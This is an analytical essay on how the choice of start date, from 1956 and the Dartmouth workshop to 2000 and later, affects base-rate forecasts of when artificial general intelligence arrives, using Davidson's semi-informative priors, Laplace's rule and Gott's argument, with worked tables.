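McCarthy and three colleagues asked for ten people and two months in the summer of 1956. McCarthy was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had helped design its Type 701 computer. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had developed the statistical theory of information.

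The Dartmouth proposal starts from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. It lists seven aspects of the problem: programming automatic computers, getting a computer to use language, neuron nets, measuring how much calculation a problem requires, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the role of randomness in creative thinking.

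Their immediate goal was only a significant advance on one or more of these problems, which they thought a carefully selected group could make in a summer. But the conjecture covered all of intelligence, and Davidson cites it to show that AGI has been a central aim of the field since it began. The conjecture doesn't include the cost condition in his definition of AGI, but it is otherwise close enough to that definition.

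The main argument for 1956 is that people have been trying, at least in part, to build AGI since then. That year, for the first time, a group of scientists proposed human intelligence in general as a research goal, to be pursued on a kind of machine that already existed, and a field grew up around that goal.

The workshop was much smaller than its reputation suggests. The planned ten people for two months would have been less than two years of one person's work, and the actual effort was smaller. According to *The Dartmouth Conference*, the organisers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500, and McCarthy didn't think they had spent all of it. The money came in December 1955, when most of the people they wanted already had firm plans for the summer. Some never came, and almost all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap.

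McCarthy remembered no real joint work. Participants who already worked on AI mostly carried on with their own approaches, and those who worked mainly on other things didn't take up AI. Nobody wrote a report. McCarthy said that he and Minsky "had theories", but only two sets of results came from computer programs. These were Arthur Samuel's work on learning in checkers and the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw for proving theorems in symbolic logic.

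He could trace only a few direct results to the summer. Minsky suggested geometry as a subject in which a program could use a figure to guide its reasoning. Rochester took up the idea at IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working theorem prover by 1959. McCarthy borrowed list processing from Newell, Simon and Shaw, which led him to begin the programming language Lisp in the autumn of 1958.

McCarthy still thought the workshop had mattered for the future of AI, mainly because it gave the subject a name. He had recently edited a collection of papers with Shannon, who wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so he chose a name for the summer study that stated the long-term goal openly. In the spring of 1958, he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they wanted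 to start an AI laboratory, and Wiesner was enthusiastic. McCarthy believed that without Dartmouth, Wiesner would have given them a blank stare.

His account needs some caution because he wrote it about thirty years later, without consulting documents or interviewing anyone, and he said himself that the job required a historian. He also had a stake in the importance of the name, since he had chosen it. But he had no obvious reason to play down his own workshop's scientific results, so he is probably right that there were few.

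The field acquired a name and a public aim in 1956, but the amount of work may not have risen suddenly that year.

### Work before Dartmouth

Several people had worked on machine intelligence before the summer of 1956. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of simplified neurons can carry out logical operations. In 1950, Turing asked whether machines can think and discussed how to program one that could pass for a person in conversation. McCarthy and Minsky spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, working on their own approaches to machine intelligence. In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues described "considerable theoretical and experimental work" on neuron nets and listed about ten researchers or groups who had done it.

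McCarthy distinguished people who had written papers about intelligent machines from people who worked on them continuously. He thought Newell and Simon began the first continuous work in 1954, and Newell deserved to be called the first professional in computer-based AI. McCarthy had been interested in the subject since 1949, but by his own account he pursued it only part-time and thought little about using computers until 1955.

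The start date is 1954 if counting begins with the first sustained effort, 1950 if it begins with the first published proposal to program a computer to think, and 1943 if it begins with the first mathematical model of a thinking network. Compared with a 1956 start, these dates add 2, 6 and 13 failures respectively.

When Davidson measures trials by research effort, he assumes that people had already completed a small number of researcher-years before 1956, partly because the first researcher-year would otherwise be an infinite percentage increase. So the founding date is a convention even in his model. It could be wrong by several years in either direction, but those years would contain little work because the early field was so small.

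### Lean years and narrower aims

Counting from 1956 treats each of the next seventy years as an equal trial, although the effort put into AI varied enormously. IBM, for example, employed Rochester, Samuel and Gelernter and produced a large share of the early programs. But McCarthy recalled that the company only tolerated AI in the 1950s, turned against it in 1959 and remained opposed until about 1983. He suspected that Rochester's enthusiasm for AI had damaged Rochester's career there.

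Governments also became less willing to fund AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British research council that funded it, and British support shrank. American military funding for open-ended AI research fell at about the same time. Another slump began around 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and many companies gave up on expert systems, which are programs built from rules that human specialists supply.

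None of these slumps stopped research, so every year still counts as at least part of a trial. Giving half weight to the seven years from 1974 to 1980 and the seven from 1987 to 1993 would remove the equivalent of seven trials, leaving 63 of the 70. A forecaster would have to discount the slump years much more heavily, or define them much more broadly, to change the total by much.

The change in researchers' aims is a more serious problem. A company that built an expert system in 1985 to choose the components for a computer order wasn't trying to build AGI. In the following decades, many researchers worked on speech recognition, translation or vision as separate problems and judged their work by progress on each. By the early 2000s, a few researchers had adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" to distinguish the original goal from what most of the field was doing.

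Whether those years count in full depends on whether reaching AGI takes a direct attempt. If it does, many of the years since 1956 contain far less relevant effort than the size of the field suggests. But Davidson also considers definitions on which AGI is a set of separate abilities, such as human-level vision, language processing, planning and social skills. On those definitions, a researcher who works only on vision is working on part of AGI. The Dartmouth proposers also divided their problem into parts, so specialisation does not in itself depart from the aim of 1956.

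Growth in the number of researchers probably matters more than slumps or specialisation. Davidson assumes 10 AI researchers in 1956 and uses a count of 22,400 who published in 2019, which implies growth of 13% a year. At that rate the field doubles in just under six years, so about half of all the work from 1956 to 2019 took place in the last six years. Yet counting each year as one trial gives 1957 the same weight as 2019. No choice of start date can correct this, because the field kept growing after every candidate date. A forecaster who wants to account for the growth should change the definition of a trial instead.

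### The hindsight objection

Nobody in 1956 could have known that AI would become a serious field, an objection that Davidson discusses in a note to his report.

The record supports the objection. According to the article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy and Shannon met Robert Morison, the Rockefeller Foundation's director of biological and medical research, in June 1955. Morison was unsure whether the foundation would fund such a visionary project, and it gave them half of what they asked for. Shannon thought a title suggesting machine intelligence would look arrogant, and IBM only tolerated the work.

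Davidson answers by telling his isolated forecaster in advance that AI will become a serious field with AGI as a central aim. He says he occasionally gives the forecaster other later facts too.

This answer needs two refinements. The first is to tell the forecaster only that the field will stay serious for as long as AGI remains unbuilt. A forecaster who learns that AGI will still be an aim in 2020 can infer that nobody succeeds before then, because researchers who had built AGI by 1975 would no longer be trying to build it. Treating each year up to 2020 as fresh evidence would then count the same failures twice. Davidson doesn't add this condition, but his calculation works with it.

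The other refinement concerns the first-trial probability. Fields that make no progress tend to lose researchers and money, so learning that AI will last is also mild evidence that its goal is achievable. Davidson's central value of 1/300 already reflects this, because it comes largely from technologies that serious fields set out to build. Someone in 1956 who didn't know that AI would last should have started lower. If they gave AI a one in four chance of becoming a serious field, and ignored the chance of AGI otherwise, their first-year estimate would have been 1/1200.

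A forecaster can also avoid hindsight by starting the count when an observer could see that the field was established. By 1965, MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology had AI research groups with steady funding from the American defence department. Starting then leaves 61 failures by the end of 2026 instead of 70, again a small change.

Whether the failures of the next few years are informative doesn't depend on what people believed in 1956. A forecaster today can use hindsight about who was working on AI and how hard they tried. Few people were working on it at first, which justifies giving the first decade less weight but not rejecting 1956 altogether.

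### 2000: affordable brain-scale computing

Davidson's latest start date for yearly trials is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. He defines this as the first year in which $1 billion could buy machines capable of 10^15 operations a second, his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the speed needed to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. This implies a price of one dollar per million operations a second, and the year comes from AI Impacts' table of historical computing prices.

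The argument for starting in 2000 is that people who tried to build AGI earlier lacked the necessary hardware, so they were certain to fail and we can learn nothing from their failures. The Type 701 that Rochester helped to design could do about 16,000 additions a second, roughly sixty billion times fewer than Carlsmith's estimate of the operations per second needed to match the human brain. If AGI requires anything like the computing power of a brain, no amount of ingenuity in 1956 could have made up the difference.

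The Dartmouth proposers conceded that their computers might lack the speed and memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and blamed their own inability to write programs that made full use of it. They may well have been wrong, but their opinion matters for the count because it shows that some of the best-informed people of the time thought AGI might need only a clever program. A start date of 2000 discards the decades of failure that followed, which are evidence against that hypothesis.

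The year also depends heavily on how Davidson defines "affordable". In his main text, he puts the fall in the price of computation from 1956 to 2020 at 11 orders of magnitude, while in a note he puts the fall since 1956 at 13.5. At these rates, the price falls tenfold every five or six years, so a budget of $100 million instead of $1 billion would move the date to about 2005. An estimate of the brain's computation a hundred times higher would move it to about 2010.

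A billion dollars was also far more than anyone would have spent on an AI project in 2000. Davidson puts the cost of the largest training run as of September 2020 at about $4.6 million, less than 0.5% of that sum. The comparison is rough because the billion dollars would buy machines, while the $4.6 million covers using them for a limited time. No supercomputer sustained the required 10^15 operations a second until IBM's Roadrunner did in 2008.

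The case for 2000 also conflicts with Davidson's own method. His forecaster may not use estimates of the computation required to develop AGI or comparisons between AI systems and the brain, but that case depends on a closely related estimate. A forecaster who follows these rules strictly couldn't choose 2000, and one who is willing to break them could also use a great deal of other evidence about how near AGI is.

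Davidson seems similarly cautious about the date. For yearly trials, he uses 2000 only in his high-end estimate and keeps 1956 in his central one. He says he gives late starts much less weight when the definition of a trial doesn't already involve speculation about computation.

### Dates after 2000

The reasoning that moves the start date from 1956 to 2000 can also support later dates. One candidate is 2012, when a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Much of the field then turned to deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Another candidate is the first half of the 2010s, when companies such as DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, began to declare AGI as their goal.

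The case for counting from 2012 is that present systems descend from the neural networks of that year rather than from the hand-written rules of earlier decades. This start date would give only 14 yearly failures to build AGI by the end of 2026.

But networks that learn were part of AI from the beginning. They were the third item on the Dartmouth list, Minsky had already built one, and Rochester had simulated others on a computer. The main changes by 2012 were more data, more computation and better training methods. The old failures would stop counting only if the old and new approaches were completely unrelated, which would be hard to argue.

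Restarting the count with each new method also keeps the record from ever growing long enough to lower the forecast, however many approaches fail. In 1985, for example, someone could have said that expert systems were a new approach and that the failures before 1980 no longer mattered. Deep learning's success may be a good reason to raise the forecast, but it isn't a reason to restart the count, because it is evidence about AI progress, which a base rate is supposed to leave out at first.

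The argument from companies' stated aims is weaker. No large company had declared an intention to build general intelligence before, but the Dartmouth proposers had announced much the same ambition in 1955. The companies did bring far more money and people. Davidson cites the several well-funded organisations explicitly trying to develop AGI as a reason not to set the first-trial probability very low, but he doesn't restart the count when they appear.

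### Effort, feasibility and method

The dates differ partly because they answer different questions. A forecaster can ask when people began to try, when success became possible, or when the work began to resemble present research. Each question also has looser and stricter versions:

| Question | Loose standard | Stricter standard | Strictest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did people begin to try? | 1800: machines replace human labour on a large scale | 1956: a field adopts general intelligence as its aim | 2010s: companies devote themselves to AGI |
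| When did success become possible? | 1945: a digital computer exists | 2000: $1 billion buys brain-scale computing power | 2008: a machine with that power exists |
| When did the work begin to resemble present research? | 1650: philosophers treat reasoning as calculation | 1956: researchers write programs and simulate neural networks | 2012: deep learning becomes a leading method |

A failure is informative only if it meets a forecaster's standard on all three questions, so the start date is the latest of the three years the forecaster accepts, one for each question. Even the loosest standard of feasibility requires a digital computer, which rules out 1650 and 1800. The loose standards give a start date of 1945, and the strictest give 2012 or a little later.

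The usual choice of 1956 applies a stricter standard of effort, requiring a field with a declared aim, but the loosest standard of feasibility. Someone who also requires brain-scale computing has to start in 2000. The disagreement between the two dates is therefore about hardware, since the field already had the right aim throughout the years between them. To count those years in full, a forecaster has to believe, as McCarthy and his colleagues did in 1955, that a good enough program could have produced AGI on the computers of the time.

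## How much the start date changes the forecast

The choice between 1956 and 2000 depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which nobody knows. A forecaster may not have to choose, because the two dates give nearly the same answer for many first-trial probabilities. Davidson tested five start dates, treating each calendar year as a trial and assuming one virtual success. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2020. The figures in the Laplace's rule column are calculated with Davidson's formula, and the others are his own.

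| Start date | Laplace's rule (1/2) | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 17% | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 43% | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

At the central value of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 discards 44 of the 64 failures, yet the forecast rises only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Under Laplace's rule the same move more than doubles it, from 20% to 43%. (The 5000 BC row counts every ancient year in full, without the weights discussed earlier.)

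Across the values people seriously defend, the first-trial probability affects the forecast much more than the start date does. In the 1956 row, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by six. In the 1/300 column, moving the start date from 1945 to 2000 multiplies it by less than 1.2. Davidson concludes that the start date makes little difference when the first-trial probability is below 1/100. After testing both start dates and virtual successes, he widened his preferred range for 2036 only from 1.5–9% to 1–10%.

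### Why the same 44 years can matter a lot or hardly at all

The forecast is m/(B+n+m), where m is the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, n is the number of failures and B is the initial median. Together, n and m cover every year from the start date to 2036, so moving the start from 1956 to 2000 reduces the denominator by 44 whatever the first-trial probability. But the size of the denominator varies greatly with that probability.

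| First-trial probability | Denominator from 1956 | Denominator from 2000 | Rise in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 81 | 37 | 119% |
| 1/50 | 129 | 85 | 52% |
| 1/100 | 179 | 135 | 33% |
| 1/300 | 379 | 335 | 13% |
| 1/1000 | 1,079 | 1,035 | 4% |

Davidson explains the pattern with a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she initially put the chance of rain on any day at 1/2, ten dry days lower her estimate to 1/12. If she started at 1/50, they lower it only to 1/60, because she expected ten dry days anyway. If she then learns that the ten days before she arrived were also dry, her estimate falls from 1/12 to 1/22 in the first case and from 1/60 to 1/70 in the second. The longer record changes her estimate substantially only if the shorter one already had.

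The same reasoning limits how much a late start date can raise the forecast. A forecaster who ignored every failure before 2021 and started with a first-year probability of 1/300 would get 16/315, or 5.1%. Counting the failures since 1956 lowers that figure by less than one percentage point, so choosing a different start date between 1956 and 2020 changes the forecast by less than a point. The start date matters more with a first-year probability of 1/100, where counting those failures lowers the forecast from 13.9% to 8.9%, and most under Laplace's rule, where it lowers the forecast from 94% to 20%.

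An early start date also limits how high the forecast can go. Even if B were zero, the forecast could not exceed m/(n+m), which is 20% for a 1956 start and 4.1% for a 1650 start. Someone who counts every year since 1650 in full therefore cannot reach 5% for 2036, however easy they thought AGI was at the outset.

Davidson argues that the failure to build AGI since 1956 is a good reason to distrust very confident forecasts of early AGI, but a poor reason to put its probability at around 1%. Forecasts that low come almost entirely from a low first-trial probability, which is a belief about the difficulty of AGI that predates the record of failure.

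The start date matters more with 0.5 virtual successes, because each failure counts double. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 then raises the forecast at 1/300 from 3.6% to 4.4%, a relative rise nearly twice as large as with one virtual success. At 1/100, the forecast rises from 6.4% to 9.9%. The start date matters less over a longer horizon, because future years also add to the denominator. With one virtual success at 1/300, the forecast at the end of 2020 for AGI by 2100 is 18% with a 1956 start and 20% with a 2000 start.

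### Rules that leave everything to the start date

Laplace's rule is sensitive to the start date because its B is only one trial long, and shorter trials make B shorter. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the effect of trial length with a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet if the past decade counts as a single trial, but 11/21, or 52%, if it counts as ten yearly trials. As the trials get shorter, the probability falls towards one half.

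Sevilla and Erdil therefore use the limit. After T years without an event, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1+t/T), so the chance of at least one is t/(T+t). This is the familiar formula with B set to zero. They also considered a prior that treats every time scale alike, but if the event has never happened, that prior assigns zero probability to it ever happening, so they add one imagined success.

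Without B, the forecaster has to choose only T, the time since the start date. Again forecasting from the end of 2020, the rule gives a probability of AGI by 2036 of 4.1% with a start date of 1650, 20% with 1956, 44% with 2000 and 67% with 2012. The rule provides no basis for choosing among these dates.

The start date matters much less for events that have happened several times than for AGI, where an earlier start adds only failures to the record. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. A record that begins with the earthquake of 2010 gave 62%, and one that begins in 1906 gave 56%. The longer record contains more quiet years but also more earthquakes, so the rate is about the same.

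They also warn against using the rule when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short, because it then gives too high a chance of success. In that case they recommend a method like Davidson's, which takes the reason into account. The rule is safe once the record is long enough to outweigh the initial belief. For someone who starts at 1/300 in 1956, the rule's forecast is at least 10% too high for any target date before 4946, about 3,000 years after the start.

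### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument in 1993 that leads to the same formula without using trials. If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, the fraction of its lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If it has lasted T years so far, it will end within t more years only if that fraction is greater than T/(T+t), which has probability t/(T+t).

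Gott's best-known example was the Berlin Wall, which he saw in 1969, when it was eight years old. By his argument, it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell twenty years later. Forecasters can apply the same argument to the wait for AGI. If the wait began in 1956, it will be 70 years old at the end of 2026 and has an even chance of ending by 2096. If it began in 2000, it has an even chance of ending by 2052.

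Davidson criticises this kind of reasoning, though he does not name Gott. It would lead someone who sees a month-old building to expect it to stand for only about another month, even though most buildings last much longer. In 1957 it would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 1958. It relies on the principle that n years of failure are equally informative about the next n years, whatever n is. This may seem reasonable for twenty or thirty years, but it is absurd for the first year of an ambitious research project.

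He accepts the reasoning as roughly right for something that has already lasted much longer than anyone expected. Whether the wait for AGI fits that description again depends on the initial belief. Seventy years is much longer than expected for someone who thought success would come within a decade, but not for someone who expected to wait three centuries.

His other objection is that a forecaster might prefer 0.5 virtual successes. He says one should then expect something that has lasted Y years to last about another 2Y. That figure is the inverse of its chance of ending in the next year. It reaches an even chance of having ended later, after another 3Y. So with a 1956 start and no initial pessimism, even odds would come around 2236 instead of 2096.

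### Trading the start date for the first-trial probability

Davidson's two forecasters, who started at 1/10 and 1/20, agree about every future trial because ten failures give the first exactly the beliefs the second began with. With one virtual success, the initial weight on each possible chance p of success is proportional to (1−p)^(B−1), and each failure multiplies that weight by 1−p. A first-trial probability of 1/10 means B is 9, so the exponent starts at 8 and reaches 18 after ten failures. A first-trial probability of 1/20 means B is 19, so the exponent starts at 18.

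The two people still disagree about the past. The first thought success within those ten trials was slightly more likely than not, at 10/19, but no success occurred. That matters when choosing between their starting assumptions, but it doesn't change either person's forecast.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N, starting a year earlier has the same effect as keeping the start in 1956 and adding one to N, so an argument about the start date is also an argument about the first-trial probability.

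| Start date, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 | First-trial probability that gives the same forecasts from 1956 |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1/256 |
| 1945 | 1/311 |
| 1800 | 1/456 |
| 1650 | 1/606 |
| 5000 BC, every year in full | about 1/7,260 |

Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 has the same effect on the forecast as keeping 1956 and raising 1/300 to 1/256. That change is very small, since Davidson thinks reasonable people could put the 1/300 three times higher or lower. Even moving the start date back to 1650 has only the same effect as halving the 1/300.

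You can always match an earlier start date by lowering the first-trial probability, but you can't always match a later one by raising it. To match Laplace's rule from 2000, a 1956 start would need an N of 2 − 44, or −42, which would make the first-trial probability negative. With one virtual success and yearly trials, no first-trial probability takes a 1956 start above 20% for 2036, so a forecaster who wants to defend a higher figure has to discard some of the early failures.

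### What stays the same when the date moves

All the comparisons so far keep the first-trial probability constant when the start date changes, a choice that seems natural but affects the forecast.

Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2056. B is then 100, and by the end of 2020 the forecast for 2036 is 16/180, or 8.9%. Now the forecaster decides that failures should count only from 2000. There are at least three ways to make the change:

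| What the forecaster keeps | B | Failures by the end of 2020 | Even odds by, as seen at the start | Forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, starting in 1956 | 100 | 64 | 2056 | 8.9% |
| First-trial probability, starting in 2000 | 100 | 20 | 2100 | 11.8% |
| Median date, starting in 2000 | 56 | 20 | 2056 | 17.4% |
| Beliefs already held in 2000 | 144 | 20 | 2144 | 8.9% |

Moving the start date later raises the forecast by about a third if the forecaster keeps the first-trial probability, and nearly doubles it if the forecaster keeps the median date. Keeping the median date has a larger effect because each year the start moves not only removes a year of failure but also shortens the initial median wait by a year, which raises the first-trial probability. The effect is smaller when the first-trial probability is 1/300, which gives a median date of 2255 for a 1956 start.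 Moving the start to 2000 then raises the forecast from 4.2% to 5.5% if the forecaster keeps that median date, or to 4.8% if the forecaster keeps 1/300.

The last row of the table shows no change. If the forecaster's belief in 2000 already reflects the earlier failures, starting the count in that year only moves those failures from n into B.

The right choice depends on where the initial belief came from. Davidson's 1/300 comes largely from how long serious scientific fields have taken to build ambitious technologies. Those times are measured from the start of the effort, so they support a particular chance of success in the first year of work, whichever year that was. This is a reason to keep the first-trial probability the same when the start date changes.

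The usual argument for starting in 2000 is that brain-scale computing first became affordable then. But the field was already 44 years old and had programming languages, university departments and trained researchers. Giving 2000 the same chance of success as a new field's first year assumes that none of this helped. The earlier work may have been useful even if its failures aren't evidence of how difficult AGI is, so a somewhat higher first-trial probability seems fair. That probability can't be derived from the reference classes, so a forecaster would have to estimate how much the earlier work had achieved.

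Keeping the median date makes sense only for someone who has grounds for that date, such as a projection of when enough computing power will be affordable. Davidson's isolated forecaster is not allowed to use such grounds. The choice of start date also matters more as failures accumulate. The two forecasters who named 2056 as their median date both have to push it back. By the end of 2020, the one who started in 1956 has moved it to 2184, and the one who started in 2000 has moved it to 2096.

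### The forecast at the end of 2026

If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, the record will contain six more failures, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, start in 1956 | AGI by 2036, start in 2000 | Even odds by, start in 1956 | Even odds by, start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2395 | 2351 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% | 2195 | 2151 |
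| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12% | 27% | 2097 | 2053 |

Each forecast for 2036 is exactly ten-sixteenths of its 2020 value, because the number of years left until 2036 (the numerator) has fallen from 16 to 10, while the number of years from the start date to 2036 (the denominator) hasn't changed. The ratio between the 1956 and 2000 forecasts is the same as it was in 2020, so for a fixed target year, the passage of time doesn't reduce the disagreement over the start date.

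The forecast fell mostly because less time is left, and very little because of the new failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 1956 start date, the forecast for the next sixteen years, to the end of 2042, is still 4.2%. The six new failures lower the forecast more when the record is short and the first-trial probability is high. With a 2000 start date, Laplace's rule gave 43% for the sixteen years after 2020 and gives 37% for the sixteen years after 2026.

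Davidson made a similar adjustment in advance, for readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive in the next few years. His overall estimate for 2036, which averages over several kinds of trial, fell from 8.0% to 4.6% when he assumed no AGI by 2025.

The new figures assume that AGI has not arrived, which depends partly on how it is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe eight definitions in current use. Their own requires AI to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level but, unlike Davidson's, sets no condition on cost. Someone who uses a less demanding definition might reasonably conclude that AGI has arrived or is about to, in which case a formula that assumes unbroken failure would not help them. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still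 treated AGI as a future event, though they noted that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected it within one to four years.

### Forecasts that use evidence of capabilities

There has been little discussion of the start date in recent debate about when AGI will arrive. Davidson knew of no earlier work that treated it as an adjustable input, although he had searched only briefly. Sevilla and Erdil discuss it as the choice of an observation period. They advise forecasters who start a record at the first known event not to count that event, because a record that starts there is certain to include it.

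Sarma and colleagues focus on four families of methods: expert surveys, prediction markets and similar platforms, models based on computation, and trend extrapolation. None of these requires counting failures from a start date. Sarma and colleagues also consider historical analogies of limited value because AGI has no precedent. This challenges Davidson's reference classes more than his start date, since the first-trial probability comes from comparing AGI with earlier technologies.

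The forecasts that Sarma and colleagues report give much earlier dates for AGI than the base rate does. In early 2026, the median date on Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, was about 2033. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues caution that Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others, that the wording of survey questions can shift the answers by decades, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI.

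No start date discussed so far produces a forecast that matches Metaculus. For a forecast made at the end of 2026 to give AGI an even chance by 2036, B and n would have to add up to ten. Even under Laplace's rule, counting could not begin before 2017. At the end of 2023, Laplace's rule with a 2000 start date gave even odds of AGI by 2047. This matches the survey only by coincidence, because the researchers were judging the state of their field, and the rule uses only the number of years without success.

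The two kinds of forecast have also moved in opposite directions. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020 and moved nearly four decades earlier in six years. The survey median moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. In the base-rate formula, the date for even odds moves two years later with every year of failure, because one year has passed and the expected wait has grown by another. Progress short of AGI cannot bring the date forward, since the formula counts every year without AGI as a failure.

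A forecaster can combine the base rate with evidence from AI capabilities by starting from the base rate and asking how strong the evidence must be to change it. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 50% takes evidence about 37 times as probable if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. With a start date of 2000, the ratio is about 33. The two ratios are 17 and 12.5 at a first-trial probability of 1/100, and 7 and 2.7 under Laplace's rule.

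## Start dates when trials are research effort or computation

When each calendar year is a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, starting the count in 1956 or in 2000 gives nearly the same forecast. The start date matters more when trials are defined by research inputs. Davidson considers two such inputs, the total work of AI researchers and the computation used for the largest AI systems. Both have grown unusually fast, so each year contains more trials. Someone using these measures in 1956 would therefore have expected AGI sooner than someone counting calendar years, and would have had to lower their estimate more when it didn't arrive. A later start date leaves out some of those failed trials, so it also raises the estimate more than it would with calendar years.

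### Counting researcher-years

A researcher-year is one person's work for one year. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total number of researcher-years so far, so a trial takes 10 researcher-years when the field has done 1,000 and 1,000 when it has done 100,000. If the total rises from R₁ to R₂, the number of trials is ln(R₂/R₁)/ln(1.01), or about 70 for every doubling and 231 for every tenfold rise.

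The case for percentages comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. A grows at a rate of δ × L × A^φ, where δ is a constant. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find. If φ is below 1, dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years. With φ = 0.5, for example, 1% more research raises A by 2.01%. Davidson assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance must also be the same for every 1% rise in R.

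There is decent evidence that φ is below 1. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1 or more, that rate would have risen. The assumption about equal chances is more of a judgement, and it suits someone who doesn't know how much work AGI will take, even to the nearest power of ten.

If the total grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials. Davidson's central growth rate is 11%, which gives ln(1.11)/ln(1.01), or about 10.5 trials a year. That makes about 670 failed trials from 1956 to the end of 2020, and about 210 from 2000. Starting in 2000 discards 69% of the failures, the same share as when each trial is a calendar year.

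The share would be very different if each researcher-year counted as one trial. About 88% of all the work up to 2020 took place after 2000, so a 2000 start would discard only 12% of the failures, and the choice of start date would matter little. Davidson rejects this definition because it leaves out diminishing returns. It also has the odd implication that after a thousand years of failure, with effort growing exponentially throughout, a forecaster would be as confident as ever that AGI would arrive in the next year.

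### Why the count can't start from zero

Davidson has to assume that people had done some work on AI before 1956, because otherwise the first researcher-year would be an infinite percentage increase. He also assumes that the total amount of work was already growing steadily by then.

He assumes ten researchers in 1956, who would add ten researcher-years in a year. For that to be steady growth of 11% a year, the field must already have done about 91 researcher-years. If it had done only 10, the same later research would contain about 890 trials up to 2020 instead of 670, and if it had done only 1, about 1,120. Nobody has a good way of choosing among these starting figures, because they depend on who counts as an AI researcher before the field had a name.

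Starting in 2000 mostly avoids the problem. The field had accumulated about 9,000 researcher-years by then, so adding or removing 90 early researcher-years would change the later count by about one trial.

Very early start dates make the problem worse. Davidson argues that they have little effect here because very few trials took place each year before 1940, but that depends on how much research had already accumulated at the start date. Growing from one researcher-year to 91 takes about 450 trials, two-thirds as many as the whole period from 1956 to 2020, even if the work was spread thinly over centuries. The commenter on Epoch AI's guide who denied that AGI research has a clear "first trial" has a stronger objection here than with calendar years, because the forecast now depends on how much work came before the first trial.

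### What a 2000 start does to the forecast

Davidson derives the first-trial probability from the one used when trials are calendar years. He reasons that if AI had grown like a typical research field, both definitions of a trial should give the same forecast. For typical growth he uses 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014, which gives about 4.2 trials a year. Growth of 11% gives 10.5, so each actual year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years.

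The old formula then works if the years are multiplied by 2.48. The 64 years from 1956 to 2020 become 159, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 become 40. With B = 299, the forecast from a 1956 start is 40/(299+159+40), or 8.0%. With a 2000 start, the 20 years of failure become 50, so the forecast is 40/(299+50+40), or 10%.

Davidson's high estimate uses 1/100 and 16% growth, so each year counts as about 3.5. With these inputs, the late start raises the forecast from 15% to 25%.

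| Trial and first-trial probability per typical year | Chance of AGI by 2020, as seen in 1956 | Forecast for 2036, start in 1956 | Start in 2000 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year, 1/300 | 18% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 13% |
| Research effort, 1/300, 11% growth | 35% | 8.0% | 10% | 28% |
| Calendar year, 1/100 | 39% | 8.9% | 12% | 33% |
| Research effort, 1/100, 16% growth | 70% | 15% | 25% | 69% |

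The first column of percentages, calculated with Davidson's formula, explains the last, because the start date matters more when AGI had seemed more likely by 2020.

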